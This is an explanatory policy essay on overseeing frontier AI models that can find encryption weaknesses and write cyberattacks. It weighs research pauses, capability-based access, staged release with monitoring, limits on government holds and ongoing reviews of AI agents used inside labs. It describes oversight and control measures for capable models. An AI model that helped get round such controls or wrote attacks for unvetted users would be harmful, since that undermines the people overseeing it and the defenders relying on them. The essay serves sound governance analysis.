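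The laboratories say that the weaknesses don't affect the new US encryption standards and are no immediate threat. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own account supports her view, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months. VandeHei reports that Google made some progress too, so a fourth laboratory could plausibly find weaknesses as well.

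However, all three companies have models near the frontier. If other countries' developers are three to six months behind, a pause could delay an attack by a few months unless they catch up sooner. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the American work, in which case more research would give it more to steal. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The companies want to keep doing research, and the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, might prefer that few others could break them.

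The dispute seems easier to settle if research on attacking older encryption is considered separately from research that tests the newer methods. Defenders already know that they should replace the older encryption, so they would learn little from a more powerful attack on it except how quickly to act. Testing the newer methods is much more useful to them, because a flaw there would mean that companies were spending years moving to something unsafe. Defenders would therefore lose little from a temporary pause on the first kind of research, but pausing the second could do real harm.

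The companies chose a middle course, at least in public. They announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. This is compatible with their argument, because someone can believe that rivals will eventually find the same weaknesses and still not want to help them do so sooner.

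Publishing a warning can also do harm. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting messages about encryption unsettled financial markets. A government that asks for secrecy while defenders prepare should probably agree on the wording of the eventual warning at the same time.

### Which lessons from banks apply

The principle that review should scale with consequences carries over well. The OCC suggests judging a bank's AI agent by what it can do, and the same test works for an AI lab. A model that can only answer questions needs less control than the same model with a browser and stored passwords. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Reviewers should therefore test the whole agent, and retest it when developers give it new tools, even if the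 model hasn't changed.

A bank usually validates a model for one purpose, but a frontier model has thousands, so no reviewer can check them all. A laboratory can instead approve access by capability. For instance, it can let everyone use a model to write code but let only vetted security teams use it to write attacks. This depends on working safeguards and honest answers from applicants.

Staged access followed by monitoring also carries over, as long as the laboratory hosts the model and can withdraw access when something goes wrong. Withdrawing access can prevent further attacks, though it can't undo one that has already happened. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer stage, monitor or withdraw access. A developer that plans to publish should finish the important tests first, because it can't recall the weights the way a bank can switch back to its old fraud model.

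Time limits would help most with government holds. A secret review with no deadline can keep a useful model from defenders without anyone having to justify it. Rules could require an official who delays a release to give the laboratory a reason and to renew the hold after, say, 30 days. When the time runs out, a more senior official should have to decide whether to release the model. Release shouldn't be automatic, because the FDA's experience suggests that reviewers make more mistakes just before a hard deadline.

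Review should also continue between releases. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's month-long assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewing a company on a fixed schedule avoids the rush before a launch and covers models that the company hasn't released. Banks similarly monitor models after approval, but they rarely have to worry about what a model does before then.

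People who want stricter control disagree about where to apply it. Apollo wants evaluators to follow a model throughout its development. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, since outsiders can't develop safety standards from private judgements. Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to White's letter. A limit on all developers would restrain Anthropic's competitors too, which makes it easier for Anthropic to support, but that is no reason to reject it.

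Those who want faster release have a good argument too. Attackers don't wait for a review, and a small bank refused a capable scanner has to defend itself with a worse one. The argument is convincing for a tool that only proposes patches to its owner's code, and for a hosted model that rivals have already matched. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals at writing attacks, and weaker still if the developer wants to publish the weights.
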